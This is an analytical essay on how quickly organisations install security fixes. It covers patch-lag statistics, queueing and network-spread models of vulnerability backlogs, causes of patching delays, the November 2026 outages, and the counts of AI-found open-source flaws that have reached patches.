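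Organisations tend to either fully fix flaws in edge devices, such as firewalls, or leave them entirely unfixed. In Verizon's 2025 report, they fully fixed about 54% of these flaws, compared with 38% for the catalogue as a whole. But GreyNoise adds that they left nearly a third entirely unfixed, the highest share of any group in the report. Some owners evidently treat firewalls as the most urgent thing to patch while others never patch them, so an average would describe few firewalls accurately.

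Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports worse results. Tenable, which also sells vulnerability software and contributed data to Verizon, sorted the flaws in CISA's catalogue by product. In nearly all of its categories, more than half of the affected machines were unfixed. Tools for software developers had the worst results, followed by virtualisation software, which lets one physical computer act as several, and by programs for managing computers remotely.

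This is hard to reconcile with the Qualys figure of 9% still open after a year. The gap is probably due partly to weighting. Qualys counts every machine, so a Windows flaw on millions of laptops far outweighs a flaw in a specialist tool. Tenable averages within each category, so specialist products count for as much as Windows does. Qualys's method is more useful for estimating how many vulnerable machines exist, while Tenable's is more relevant to an attacker looking for a way into a particular company.

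Household devices barely appear in these figures because the data come from companies that pay to have their networks scanned. Patch delays for household devices probably vary widely, as they do between desktop Firefox and home routers that contain wolfSSL. Cisco's 232 days give some idea of how slowly network equipment is updated, even when a large vendor has published the fix and a professional team manages the equipment.

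### From OpenSSL in 2002 to the present

Some owners install fixes quickly while others take much longer, and this pattern is much older than these data sets. In July 2002 the developers of OpenSSL, the encryption library that later had the Heartbleed flaw, announced flaws that let attackers take over a server remotely. Rescorla (2003), in *Security Holes... Who Cares?*, identified vulnerable servers immediately after the announcement and probed them over the following weeks to see which ones administrators had fixed. After two weeks, more than two thirds were still vulnerable.

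Patching then slowed until September, when somebody released a worm (a program that spreads between machines on its own) that exploited the same flaw. After that, a second wave of administrators installed the fix, which had been available for weeks.

A simple exponential cannot produce a second wave of patching. The worm did not make the fix any easier to install, so the administrators who reacted to it could have acted earlier, and their β had depended on how much danger they saw. Later evidence is consistent with this, including the Moody's figures on ransomware flaws. In its 2024 report, Verizon credited a very efficient response across the industry with limiting the damage from Log4j, but doubted that owners could repeat such an effort for every flaw. A half-life measured during an emergency is therefore a bad guide to how quickly owners install fixes in an ordinary month, or in a month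 when Microsoft alone releases a thousand.

The Heartbleed vulnerability was an emergency as soon as it was announced in April 2014, because it allowed anyone to read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric and colleagues (2014) estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites were initially vulnerable. When they scanned the million most visited sites two days after the announcement, 11% of those using encryption were still vulnerable. Patching levelled off after about two weeks, and 3% were still vulnerable almost two months after the announcement.

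So at least half of the vulnerable sites had the fix within two days, far faster than the average for any company in the Verizon or Qualys data. Patching then slowed. Despite worldwide publicity, between one in eighteen and one in eight of these sites were still vulnerable after two months, whereas the initial pace would have left almost none after one. The researchers also ran an experiment in which they notified the operators of vulnerable machines, about 150,000 in all. Notification raised the rate of patching by nearly 50%, so at least some of the remaining owners had only needed to be told that their own machines were vulnerable.

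Scans like these can only detect machines that respond over the internet. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa et al., 2015) covers programs on people's own computers, such as browsers, media players and document readers. It used five years of data from 8.4 million machines running Symantec's security software to track fixes for 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs. By the time a working attack on a flaw came out, a median of at most 14% of vulnerable machines had the fix. Fixes were installed sooner for programs that updated themselves and on computers belonging to security analysts.

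They also found that a machine can remain vulnerable after its owner has installed the fix. Two programs may contain the same flawed code, and an owner may update only one of them, or keep an old copy of a program without ever opening it. The team demonstrated attacks that worked by launching such forgotten copies. Eighty of the flaws were in code that two programs shared, and for these the two fixes came out a median of 11 days apart and at most 118 days apart. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites these figures in describing the study's work on patch deployment, but they measure the time between two vendors' releases, not how long owners took to install the fixes.

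Many of the programs that Nappa and colleagues studied did not usually update automatically. Automatic updating has since become normal for browsers and common on company laptops, which is the most likely reason that median patch times for endpoints are now under two weeks. Server patching has changed less. In 2002, more than two thirds of the servers Rescorla studied were still vulnerable after 14 days, and two decades later, half of the WebLogic systems in the Qualys records were still vulnerable after 125 days.

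## How backlogs form and what they measure

Abbasi said the 2025 results were worse because defenders had more to fix, although they worked as fast as ever. That explanation treats patching as a queue. Flaws join the queue when someone finds them and leave when someone fixes them, and the backlog is the flaws still waiting. If flaws arrive faster than people can fix them, the backlog grows every month, however hard the team works.

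### A team that can fix 400 flaws a month

Suppose a company learns of 500 flaws a month on its systems and its staff can fix 400, which is their remediation capacity. The backlog grows by 100 a month and reaches 1,200 after a year. If the staff fix flaws in the order they arrive, a flaw added at that point waits three months.

If discovery doubles to 1,000 flaws a month from the start, the backlog grows by 600 a month and reaches 7,200 after a year. At that point, a new flaw waits 18 months for a fix. Doubling discovery makes the backlog grow six times as fast because only the flaws beyond the team's capacity accumulate. The team still fixes 400 a month, so a report that counts only completed fixes would show no change.

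Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, builds this arithmetic into a model of a company's whole network. Each system has a pool of U hidden flaws, which grows as people add new code and change settings. In each period, people find a share λ of the pool, which depends on how much software the system exposes and how hard they look. AI multiplies that share by k. Some findings are false or need no action, so only a fraction θ joins the queue. The number of arrivals is

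a = θkλU

While the team has enough work to stay busy, the backlog changes by a − μ in each period, where μ is its capacity. It stops growing only if a is no greater than μ, so the critical value of k is

k* = μ/(θλU)

The company in the example had 500 arrivals before discovery sped up, so its k* is 400/500 = 0.8, and it was already falling behind. A company with the same capacity but 100 arrivals could absorb a fourfold rise in discovery, about as large as the rise in CVEs over the year to October 2026.

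The formula for k* holds only while the pool of undiscovered flaws stays about the same size. Faster discovery shrinks that pool, so Faghani separates an initial shock from the later flow of discoveries, which depends on how fast people introduce new flaws.

Overload also affects triage, the work of checking each finding, judging its urgency and deciding who should deal with it. In the model, triage quality is 1 as long as staff can sort everything that arrives. Beyond that, it falls to 1/(1 + γ(L − 1)), where L is the number of arrivals divided by the number staff can sort, and γ sets how strongly overload reduces quality. If γ is 1 and twice as many findings arrive as staff can sort, quality halves. The model then doubles the danger from every flaw in the backlog, because urgent flaws wait behind trivial ones. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes this overload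 among people who receive reports of flaws, and says it has forced some reporting programmes to close.

Faghani also accounts for AI speeding up attackers. If a company takes 40 days to fix a flaw and attackers need 30 to build a reliable attack, its systems are exposed for 10 days. If attackers become three times as fast, they need only 10 days, and the exposure lasts 30 days.

The last part of the model concerns spread. An attacker who takes over one system can use it to reach others, and succeeds more easily against systems with larger backlogs. A break-in spreads through the network if

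κρ(M) > δ

Here M is a table of how easily an attacker can move between each pair of systems, ρ(M) is its largest eigenvalue (a measure of how strongly the network is connected), κ scales the overall strength of spread, and δ is the rate at which defenders contain compromised systems. Larger backlogs raise the entries in M, so a company that falls behind on fixes can cross this threshold even if it adds no connections.

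### What the simulation can and cannot show

Faghani ran the model on simulated networks of 260 systems for 70 time steps, with k ranging from 1 to 10. Backlogs and risk both rose with k. Risk here means the extent of compromise, weighted by each system's importance. Risk was higher in networks with hubs or many short paths than in randomly connected ones.

Another test compared two remedies in a network with hubs, with k set at 8. The first doubled remediation capacity. The second was segmentation, which divides a network so that a break-in spreads less easily. The simulation represented segmentation by weakening every connection by 60%.

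| Remedy | Average backlog per system | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled capacity | 0.330 | 0.657 |
| Segmentation | 0.883 | 0.828 |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 |

In the paper's results, doubling remediation capacity left much less risk than segmentation did, and adding segmentation to the doubled capacity helped only a little. This contradicts the abstract's claim that in networks with hubs, segmentation can limit the spread of break-ins better than faster remediation alone. Faghani mentions rerunning the comparison after revising the model, so that claim may describe an earlier version.

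Extra capacity probably won because it slowed the spread almost as much as segmentation did and also reduced the number of initial break-ins, which segmentation leaves unchanged. In the equations, a system's susceptibility to attack from its neighbours is 1 − exp(−0.55B), where B is its backlog. At the average backlogs in the table, this is about 0.17 with doubled capacity and 0.38 with segmentation. Doubling capacity therefore cut susceptibility by about 57%, while segmentation weakened the connections by 60%.

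The ranking could reverse in a more overloaded company. If doubling capacity reduced the average backlog from ten flaws per system to five, susceptibility would fall only from 0.996 to 0.94, and segmentation would slow the spread far more. The abstract's claim may well be right for such companies, but the published test does not show it.

Faghani calls the simulation synthetic and presents its results as a check on how the model behaves. The capacities, connections and the 0.55 are assumptions, and the paper's narrow error margins reflect only variation between random runs. In all three rows of the table, attackers needed an average of no more than two and a half of the 70 steps to take over a fifth of the network, weighted by importance. The published rule for updating each system's state also gives systems no way to recover, so the simulation does not test the threshold for spread, which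 depends on containment.

The rise in risk with k follows from Faghani's assumption that attackers can use only flaws in the backlog. Under that assumption, a flaw nobody has reported is harmless, so more discovery can only add to the danger. The simulation therefore cannot support the strong claim that further discovery leaves defenders worse off, but it does show how quickly a backlog can grow if capacity stays fixed.

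### How much owners actually fix

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* gives the totals behind the Qualys remediation curve. Owners' systems had 527.3 million cases (one flaw on one machine) in the year to October 2025, compared with 295.8 million the year before and 68.7 million in the year to October 2022. These totals include cases that owners later fixed, so the 527.3 million were never all open at once. About 184 million were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, and Verizon expects about 47 million to stay open for the foreseeable future.

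Verizon also says that defenders patched 63.7 million cases in 2025 before CISA listed the flaw, up from 48.9 million in 2024. This count excludes fixes made after the listing, which were the majority, so dividing it by the 527 million, which gives about one in eight, would understate the share of cases that owners fixed.

Multiplying each year's total cases by the share closed gives a better idea of capacity. Owners closed about 216 million cases within 28 days in the year to October 2024 and 343 million in the year after. The number closed rose by 59%, while the total number of cases rose by 78%. If capacity had been fixed, the number closed would not have risen. To match the previous year's share, owners would have had to close about 385 million.

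Alex Pinto, the report's lead author, drew a bleaker conclusion at a presentation in May. "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore. It's impossible," Pinto said, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, and urged companies to give attackers fewer ways in. That may be true of the slowest systems, but owners resolved far more cases in total in 2025 than in 2024.

Older research also found that organisations with larger backlogs close more flaws. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 3* (2019) analysed nearly 300 customers of Kenna Security, which commissioned the study and sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first. Organisations of all sizes could typically close about one in ten of their flaws. Cyentia Institute explains elsewhere that this is a monthly rate, and that firms with ten times as many open flaws closed roughly ten times as many. A later volume in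 the series put the rate at about 15% a month, according to GRC Outlook.

If a company closes a tenth of its open flaws each month, its backlog settles at ten times the number of new flaws that arrive each month, because at that size the company closes flaws as fast as they arrive.

| | Team that fixes 400 a month | Team that fixes 10% of open flaws a month |
|---|---|---|
| 500 arrivals a month | backlog grows by 100 a month | backlog settles at 5,000 |
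| 1,000 arrivals a month | backlog grows by 600 a month | backlog settles at 10,000 |
| Average wait | keeps getting longer | ten months in both cases |

The middle claim, that further discovery gives defenders almost nothing, holds only if owners work much like the first team, because the second team removes twice as many flaws when discovery doubles. The two teams differ in how long flaws wait for a fix, but both backlogs grow when discovery speeds up, so a growing backlog can't distinguish them. In Verizon's data, the share of flaws still open on day 28 rose, so owners as a group fell somewhere between the two teams.

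The one-in-ten figure comes from comparing different firms, and large firms have more staff as well as more flaws. It doesn't show that a single firm would fix ten times as many flaws if it had ten times as many to fix.

In the second quarter of 2026, Bank of America brought in about 1,000 contractors to help some 3,000 of its own technical staff fix flaws that Mythos and other AI models had found. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, disclosed this on 14 October (Faridi, 2026, *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*). According to the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, the bank feared that it could not get through everything Mythos had found quickly enough (*美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工*, 2026). Moynihan expected the cost to fall over time, which fits Faghani's initial shock better than a permanent rise in newly found flaws.

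The cost of the work is unclear. Kobie (2026), in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*, reports that the bank spent hundreds of millions of dollars in a quarter, but that figure also covers work on its anti-money-laundering controls, and Moynihan did not separate the two.

Hiring a third more people would raise the example team's capacity from 400 to about 533, if the new staff were as productive as the existing staff. That is enough for 500 arrivals a month but not for 1,000. Few of the trailing-edge firms that worry Murphy and Stone could hire on that scale. Working faster can also cause problems. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that in November Moynihan blamed recent technical failures in banking on patching systems in real time.

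### One update can close hundreds of flaws

All these figures count flaws, or flaws on machines, but owners install updates, and one update can fix many flaws. Suppose a company has 1,000 laptops and the month's Windows update fixes 50 flaws. If each flaw on each laptop counts as one case, the company closes 50,000 cases with 1,000 installations. If next month's update fixes 500 flaws, the same number of installations closes 500,000 cases. Each Windows update also includes the earlier fixes, so a laptop that has missed three months of updates needs only the latest one.

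A tenfold rise in CVEs therefore does not necessarily mean ten times as much installation work, and a rise in closed cases does not prove that anyone worked harder. Some of the 59% increase in Verizon's data may come from updates that fixed several catalogued flaws at once. This effect is probably smaller in Verizon's data than for CVEs in general, because the median organisation had only 16 catalogued flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11.

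In Faghani's terms, an owner's arrivals are separate updates. If vendors put more fixes into each update as k rises and discovery speeds up, the owner has fewer jobs per flaw and may never reach the limit. Bundling doesn't reduce the work for the people who write the fixes, because they still have to repair each flaw in the code.

Batching helps more with some vendors than others. Kenna's customers fixed half of their Microsoft flaws within 37 days, but fixing half took 549 days for Oracle and 578 for IBM. The Cyentia Institute took this as strong evidence for releasing patches on a schedule and distributing them automatically. It also noted that Java, an Oracle product, is notoriously hard to update without breaking something, so the way vendors release patches explains only part of the difference.

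A company that runs 300 specialist programs gets less benefit, because each program may need its own update and test. Software that a company wrote for itself gets no vendor updates.

Batching raises throughput, the number of flaws a company can fix in a month, but it does not shorten the delay before each fix. If a company installs every update on all its laptops exactly 60 days after release, its backlog is about 100 at 50 new flaws a month and about 1,000 at 500 a month, even though nobody has fallen behind. Hiring would clear the queue in the earlier example, but it would not reduce this backlog if the 60 days are a fixed waiting period in the company's update policy.

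### Fixing the few flaws that attackers will use

The size of a backlog is also a poor guide to the danger, because an attacker needs only one way into a machine. Suppose each unfixed flaw has an independent 2% chance that an attacker will use it against the machine. The chance of a break-in is then 18% with 10 flaws, 87% with 100, and 98% with 200. A team that fixed a random half of the 200 flaws would do a lot of work to reduce the chance from 98% to 87%. If it could identify the few flaws attackers would use, it could fix those and leave the rest for later.

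Past experience favours this strategy. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* found published exploit code, meaning a program that carries out the attack, for 23% of published flaws, and evidence of attacks on only 2%. *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 2* (2019) searched more than 500 organisations for about 108,000 CVEs and found only a third of them anywhere. Only 5% of the CVEs were both found and had known exploits. Kenna Security (2019) concluded that companies appeared to have the resources to deal with all their high-risk flaws.

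Yet most companies in the third volume could barely keep up with new high-risk flaws, if at all. The second volume suggests that they used much of their capacity to fix other flaws. Companies had fixed 70% of their high-risk flaws, but these made up only 16% of everything they fixed. Bundling fixes into one update makes this look more wasteful than it was. If an update fixes one high-risk flaw and nine harmless ones, only 10% of the fixes count as high-risk, even if the harmless ones took no extra effort.

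If 5% of the flaws in the earlier example are dangerous, 25 dangerous flaws arrive each month, or 50 after discovery doubles. A team that can fix 400 flaws a month could fix all of these immediately if it could recognise them, even while its total backlog grew by 600 a month. If it chose flaws at random from each month's arrivals, it would leave an average of 5 dangerous ones unfixed each month before the doubling and 30 afterwards.

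Severity ratings are not much help in choosing which flaws to fix first. Fixing every flaw rated 7 or higher out of 10 would have covered 53% of the flaws with exploits, and two thirds of the effort would have gone on flaws without them. By November 2026, about 7,900 new CVEs a month were rated high or critical (7 or above), more than twice the total number of CVEs published in November 2025.

The existence of exploit code used to be a better guide. Cyentia Institute found that attackers were seven times as likely to use a flaw if it had exploit code. Combined with the 2% and 23% figures, this implies that attackers used about 5.9% of flaws with exploit code and 0.8% of those without. A company that fixed only the flaws with exploit code would have fixed less than a quarter of the list, but about two thirds of the flaws that attackers used.

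This rule becomes less useful once AI can write working exploit code for almost any flaw, because a company that fixes every flaw with exploit code then has to fix almost all of them. The danger may also grow, depending on why exploit code and attacks went together. If a lack of code had been holding attackers back, the share of flaws they use could rise from 2% towards 5.9%. But the share might hardly change if researchers mostly wrote code for flaws that already interested attackers, since having code doesn't make an obscure program more rewarding to attack. Cyentia found that detected attacks rose fivefold when exploit code came out, which suggests that attackers had been short of code, though publicity around the release may explain some of the rise.

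Companies can also use recent attacks to decide which flaws to patch first. Verizon and the firm Empirical Security studied six years of records on about 1,000 flaws to see how likely attackers were to return to a flaw within the next 30 days. The probability roughly halved once 30 days had passed since the last known attack, halved again by 90 days, and again by about nine months. After a year it was about the same as for a flaw that nobody had attacked. Verizon therefore suggests that a flaw under attack now, even one that CISA has not listed, may deserve attention before a listed flaw that attackers have dropped.

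A flaw's age is much less informative. Nearly half of the 991 catalogued flaws with activity in the past year were attacked almost every day, and four fifths of the flaws attacked that often had received their CVE numbers before 2024.

Verizon's rule also has weaknesses. It depends on observed attacks, so it cannot protect the first victims. It also relies on attackers being able to build tools and keep scanning for vulnerable machines for only a limited number of flaws at once. Verizon warns that AI could remove that limit.

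Knowledge of the company's own network should stay useful for longer, because making exploits easier to write doesn't change which machines are reachable from the internet or which hold customer records. Faghani recommends ranking flaws partly by whether an attacker can reach the system, how important it is, and how many other systems it connects to. To do that, a company needs an accurate list of its machines and the software on them, which Equifax lacked in 2017.

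## Why owners delay installing fixes

Even an owner who knows which flaws are dangerous may take weeks to install the fixes. Once staff have found the machines that need a fix, they have to test it, get permission to install it, wait until the machines can be taken out of use, restart them, and check that everything still works. Only the steps that take staff time get slower as more flaws are found. The claim that further discovery gives defenders almost nothing therefore depends partly on how much of the lag is staff work rather than waiting.

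### Patching a state's hospitals

Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues (2022), in *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, studied patching at an Australian state's health service. The agency in charge had hired an American company to patch its 1,500 servers, and the two met every two weeks to review a spreadsheet of tasks. The researchers analysed the spreadsheet from October 2016 to May 2021 and sat in on 66 of the meetings.

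In each monthly round of patches, the agency's staff had to obtain a new patch within two days, assess it by the end of the first week, test it by the end of the second, and install it by the end of the fourth. They had to resolve any remaining problems before the next round.

Of 232 completed tasks, 132 ran late and 57 finished on time. The researchers excluded the other 43, mostly because they were duplicates, were unrelated to patching or lacked dates. About 70% of the usable tasks were therefore late, but this is not the share of patches that were late, because many tasks recorded a problem or a request. The researchers also excluded 36 unfinished tasks, which may include some of the longest delays.

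Installing patches accounted for 54% of the delays, testing for 15%, and checking the results for another 15%. The longest delays came before installation, in assessment and testing, where late tasks overran by an average of 3.6 months.

The researchers found 417 instances of nine causes, or about three for each late task. Poor coordination accounted for 25% of the instances, and waiting for information from colleagues or vendors accounted for 17%. The other causes included complicated patches, inadequate tools, too few staff and limits on when a service could go down. In one case, staff asked to move a server's patching slot because it clashed with a backup, and five weeks later they still had no answer from the business side. In another, replacing old versions of a web browser on some servers took 11 months instead of the one week allowed, partly because somebody had to approve a quote.

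Restarts were a particular problem because many patches take effect only after one, and some need several, which could overrun the usual four-hour slot. Hospitals were reluctant to lose a service for that long and often asked to postpone. The agency also banned changes at certain times. Because of one such freeze in late 2019, the team planned to install November's Microsoft patches in early December and skip the December round.

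Most of these delays would have been just as long with half as many flaws, which fits a fixed delay better than a queue. But Dissanayake and colleagues also found that delays grew as patches became more numerous and varied, because staff had more combinations of software to check. Experienced staff became overloaded, which held up the difficult tasks that needed them. Coordination probably matters less in a company that patches its own machines than it did in this study, where two organisations and many hospitals had to agree.

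### What software can take over

Automatic updating works well for laptops but may not be enough to prevent delays on servers. *An Empirical Study of Automation in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Jayatilaka and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 17 people who managed patches in Australian healthcare and had an average of 22 years' experience. Their software already downloaded most patches, scanned for known flaws, installed fixes and restarted machines on schedule.

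In a typical group of 1,800 servers, 1,200 received their patches automatically. Staff supervised patching on another 200, usually because something had gone wrong, such as a program failing to restart. They patched the remaining 400 by hand. One manager said that a client in the middle of several missions might refuse to let a system go down, and that no tool could resolve such a refusal.

People also did most of the preparation. They judged how much each flaw mattered to their own organisation, read the vendor's notes to find settings they had to change first, and agreed times with everyone affected. Each month, one person exported the details of all 1,800 servers into a 27-column spreadsheet and searched it for free slots. Another managed hundreds of products with a tool that could patch only half of them.

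The interviews took place in late 2021. Current AI models can read release notes, write search scripts and investigate error messages, so they could take over some of the work the interviewees did by hand. A hospital would still have to agree to the restart. Better software could reduce the number of restarts, and one interviewee wanted a way to identify patches that did not need one.

Automation can also spread a bad patch faster. The teams lacked the resources to test every patch for desktop computers, so they installed each one on 10% of machines, then 30%, then the remaining 60%. If a patch caused trouble in the first group, they could delay it for the others. This compromise between installing immediately and testing thoroughly uses some of the owner's own machines as the test.

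### Medical equipment, old products and hidden components

A hospital scanner may contain an ordinary Windows computer, but the hospital often cannot install a patch until the manufacturer confirms that it does not affect the scanner. A hospital that installs the patch sooner may lose the manufacturer's support or endanger patients. In factories, patching the computers that control machinery may require stopping production, so patches can wait months for a planned shutdown.

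Vendors stop issuing ordinary patches for a product once its support ends. The Australian health service could replace such a system, retire it or pay the vendor for extended support. All three options were expensive, and most of the old systems ran critical medical services, so a failed replacement could do serious harm. The teams Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed aimed to patch 99% of their servers and usually did not finish the last 1%, partly because of old systems.

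An old system can also delay patches for newer ones. One interviewee described a Windows security patch that stopped Windows 10 computers from printing through machines running Windows 2003. The vendor's notes did not mention the change that caused the problem, so the staff searched public forums until they identified it.

Before owners can install a fix, they have to find out which machines are affected, and this takes longer when the flawed software is a component inside another product. When the Log4j flaw appeared, one team wrote a small program to look for certain files and ran it on every server. That works on servers the owner controls, but not on a sealed device such as a router, whose owner may not be able to see what software is inside.

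### When waiting makes sense

A patch can break the system it was meant to protect. One interviewee, whose organisation managed about 2,500 servers, recalled months when it had to undo patches on 20, 30 or 40 of them, sometimes by restoring the whole server from a copy. Waiting lets other owners find a patch's faults first, but it also gives attackers more time to exploit the vulnerability.

*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie et al., 2002) treated the decision of when to install a patch as a choice between two risks. The risk from a bad patch falls after release as early users discover faults and the vendor corrects them, while the risk of a break-in rises as attackers learn to use the flaw. The best time to install is when the second risk overtakes the first. The paper estimated that good times to install were about 10 and 30 days after release, based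 on data about security patches that vendors later corrected or withdrew.

A simple version of the trade-off shows what moves the best date. Let q be the chance that a patch is faulty when released, and g the share of remaining faults that other users find each day. Installing a faulty patch costs the owner F. On each day of waiting, there is a chance h of a break-in that costs A. The expected cost of installing after t days is roughly

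C(t) = qF·exp(−gt) + hAt

The first term falls as faults come to light, and the second grows with each day of exposure. Waiting one more day is worthwhile as long as it reduces the first term by more than it adds to the second. The best day is therefore

t* = (1/g) × ln(gqF/(hA))

If hA is larger than gqF, the owner should install at once.

Suppose that 5% of patches are faulty, users find a tenth of the remaining faults each day, a break-in costs five times as much as a bad patch, and the chance of a break-in is one in 5,000 per day. The best time to install is then day 16. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the best date depends on these factors.

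| Change from the starting case | Best day to install |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Break-ins four times as likely each day | 2 |
| Patches twice as likely to be faulty | 23 |
| Both of these changes | 9 |
| Users find only 2% of remaining faults each day | 0 |

The starting case assumes that attacks can begin on the day a fix is released. If attackers instead needed 30 days to build an attack, waiting would add no risk of attack during those 30 days, and the owner should install on day 30. This safe period shrinks as attackers get faster. An owner who learned twenty years ago to wait a month may have been right at the time, but that wait may now be too long.

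Having more fixes to install does not necessarily change t*, the best time to install them. If an update contains twice as many fixes, and each is as likely as before to cause trouble and to close a flaw that attackers would use, the danger of a bad update and the danger of waiting both double, so t* stays about the same. But attackers never use most published flaws. If AI mainly adds fixes for such flaws, the danger of a bad update grows faster than the danger of waiting, and a longer delay becomes reasonable. The same happens if vendors hurry and test less. Owners could avoid this problem by installing the one urgent fix separately, but many updates come as a single package.

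The last row of the table is less obvious. Waiting helps only if somebody finds the patch's faults in the meantime. When faults stay hidden for months, the owner risks attack for almost no benefit. The same would happen if every owner waited for others to go first, because nobody would be testing the patch in normal use.

### The outages of November 2026

Within six days in November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, and the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency. Hendrix and Faler thought this suggested that rushed patching was breaking systems. If so, owners would have a strong new reason to be cautious about installing fixes. The explanations given so far support a link to patching in only one case.

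| Organisation | Start | Explanation given | Rushed security patch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 November | hidden defect, linked to an update begun in July | not shown |
| FAA | 13 November | router installed on a faulty fibre line | no sign of one |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | "software bug" | unknown |
| NSA | 17 November | patching, according to the US intelligence chief; routine maintenance, according to the agency | asserted, not documented |
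| Apple | 17 November | "internal update" | unknown |

Microsoft's failure cut off email and other services in more than 70 countries for almost a day. In its incident report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) traced the failure to a Windows defect that affected only the configuration its email service used. Planned maintenance had taken some servers out of use, traffic from another service had moved onto the rest, and North American demand was at its peak. The servers could normally have handled this load, but the defect made them stop responding.

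Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, links the defect to a summer update. Microsoft called the update a network fix but did not immediately say what it was for, according to Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. So a faulty fix apparently caused the outage, but nothing published shows that it was a security fix or that anyone rushed it. The fix had been in place for about four months before the outage, so an owner who waited the 30 days that Beattie and colleagues suggested would not have avoided a fault like this one.

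The FAA's failure stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. The agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that technicians had tried and failed to install a router at a site in Arkansas in October. AP's *Kan. Congresswoman grills FAA boss on nationwide groundstop* (2026) reports that when they returned on 13 November, one of them forced the installation through without knowing that the fibre line was faulty. The installation set off a flood of messages that spread from the backup copper line through the network.

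*New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the contractor, L3Harris, instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, while the router's maker said that its device had worked as the installer configured it. None of these accounts involves a security patch. The technicians were replacing old equipment, as owners also have to do when a product can no longer get patches, and the accident shows that replacement has its own risks.

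JPMorgan Chase and Apple have revealed much less. The bank said a software bug had affected its internal hardware systems and delayed customers' transactions. Apple said an internal update had caused its outage, but did not say whether it was a security update. Either failure could have come from a rushed security patch or from routine work.

The best example of a possible patching accident is an outage at the NSA. In October, after AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, officials urged owners to update quickly. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems had failed to come back online after these updates and that the same thing had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that an internal network for classified information had gone down during "scheduled routine maintenance". The two accounts could both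 be true, since routine maintenance can include installing patches, but no technical report confirms Clayton's.

Clayton was less specific before Congress the next day, attributing the outages as a group to maintenance and technical changes. The ABC News headline, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), goes further than that testimony. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science, complained to ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything.

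Senator Mark Warner said there was "good reason to believe" that efforts to make systems safer had caused the disruptions. Mark Giles thought the timing was "a bit of a coincidence". He is research director at the company that owns Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about failing services. Giles said in *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) that Downdetector usually records a little more than one large US outage a week. It recorded four that week, but two other weeks in the past year had more, and large outages have generally become rarer since about 2022.

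October is better evidence than November. Microsoft released more than a thousand fixes that month and owners were hurrying to patch PHP, yet Downdetector recorded few outages. If hurried patching often brought down large public services, there should have been more. However, Downdetector's data do not show what caused an outage, and they omit failures the public doesn't notice, such as one on a classified network. Bank of America's chief executive did blame recent banking failures on patching in real time. Hurried patches probably do cause some outages, but the five November cases do not show that they cause many.

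### Who bears the harm

Even an owner who estimates every risk correctly may wait too long, because break-ins also harm other people. In the starting case above, the owner counts only its own losses and installs on day 16. If a break-in costs customers and other outsiders twice as much as it costs the owner, the best date for everyone together is day 5. Economists call harm to people who had no say in a decision an externality.

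Most of the people whose records attackers stole from Equifax had not chosen to do business with the company. WannaCry, a worm that spread in 2017 through a flaw Microsoft had already fixed, disabled systems in Britain's National Health Service. A worm uses each machine it infects to attack others, so one owner's delay in patching raises the risk for other owners.

Household devices are an extreme case. Attackers can take over a home router and use it to attack someone else while its owner notices nothing worse than a slow connection. If a break-in does the owner almost no harm, t* has no upper limit, and the trouble of installing the update is reason enough never to do it.

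Delay can also suit individual staff better than it suits their employer. A bad patch causes trouble within hours, and everyone knows who installed it. Hanson reports that the day after the air traffic failure, the US transportation secretary was blaming "contractor error or a faulty piece of equipment". A missed patch may never lead to a break-in, and if it does, the damage can take months to surface, as it did at Equifax. A manager who refuses a restart keeps a service running that night, but the security team has to answer for any break-in that follows.

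Owners who install a new patch early discover its faults, and those who wait get a corrected version. Nobody pays the early installers for this, so each owner would prefer somebody else to go first, and fewer install early than would be best for all of them. Vendors can partly solve this by automatically releasing an update to a small share of machines and watching for failures, as the Australian teams did with their own desktops.

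The firms whose neglect Murphy and Stone considered fairly rational faced little risk of attack, because skilled attackers were scarce. If AI makes attacks more common, that risk rises and the best date to install a fix moves earlier, even for owners who care only about themselves. But owners have to notice the higher risk before they can act on it, and in 2002 many administrators did not install the OpenSSL fix until a worm was already spreading.

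## Flaws that wait for a fix to be written and released

Even an owner who is ready to patch at once has to wait until a fix is released. According to Anthropic's account from May, progress now depends mostly on the earlier work of checking flaws, reporting them and writing fixes. If that is right, faster installation would do little about most of the flaws AI has found, because nobody has written fixes for them yet.

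### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

The most detailed evidence is a public dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. These were the counts on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
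| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| All reports | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

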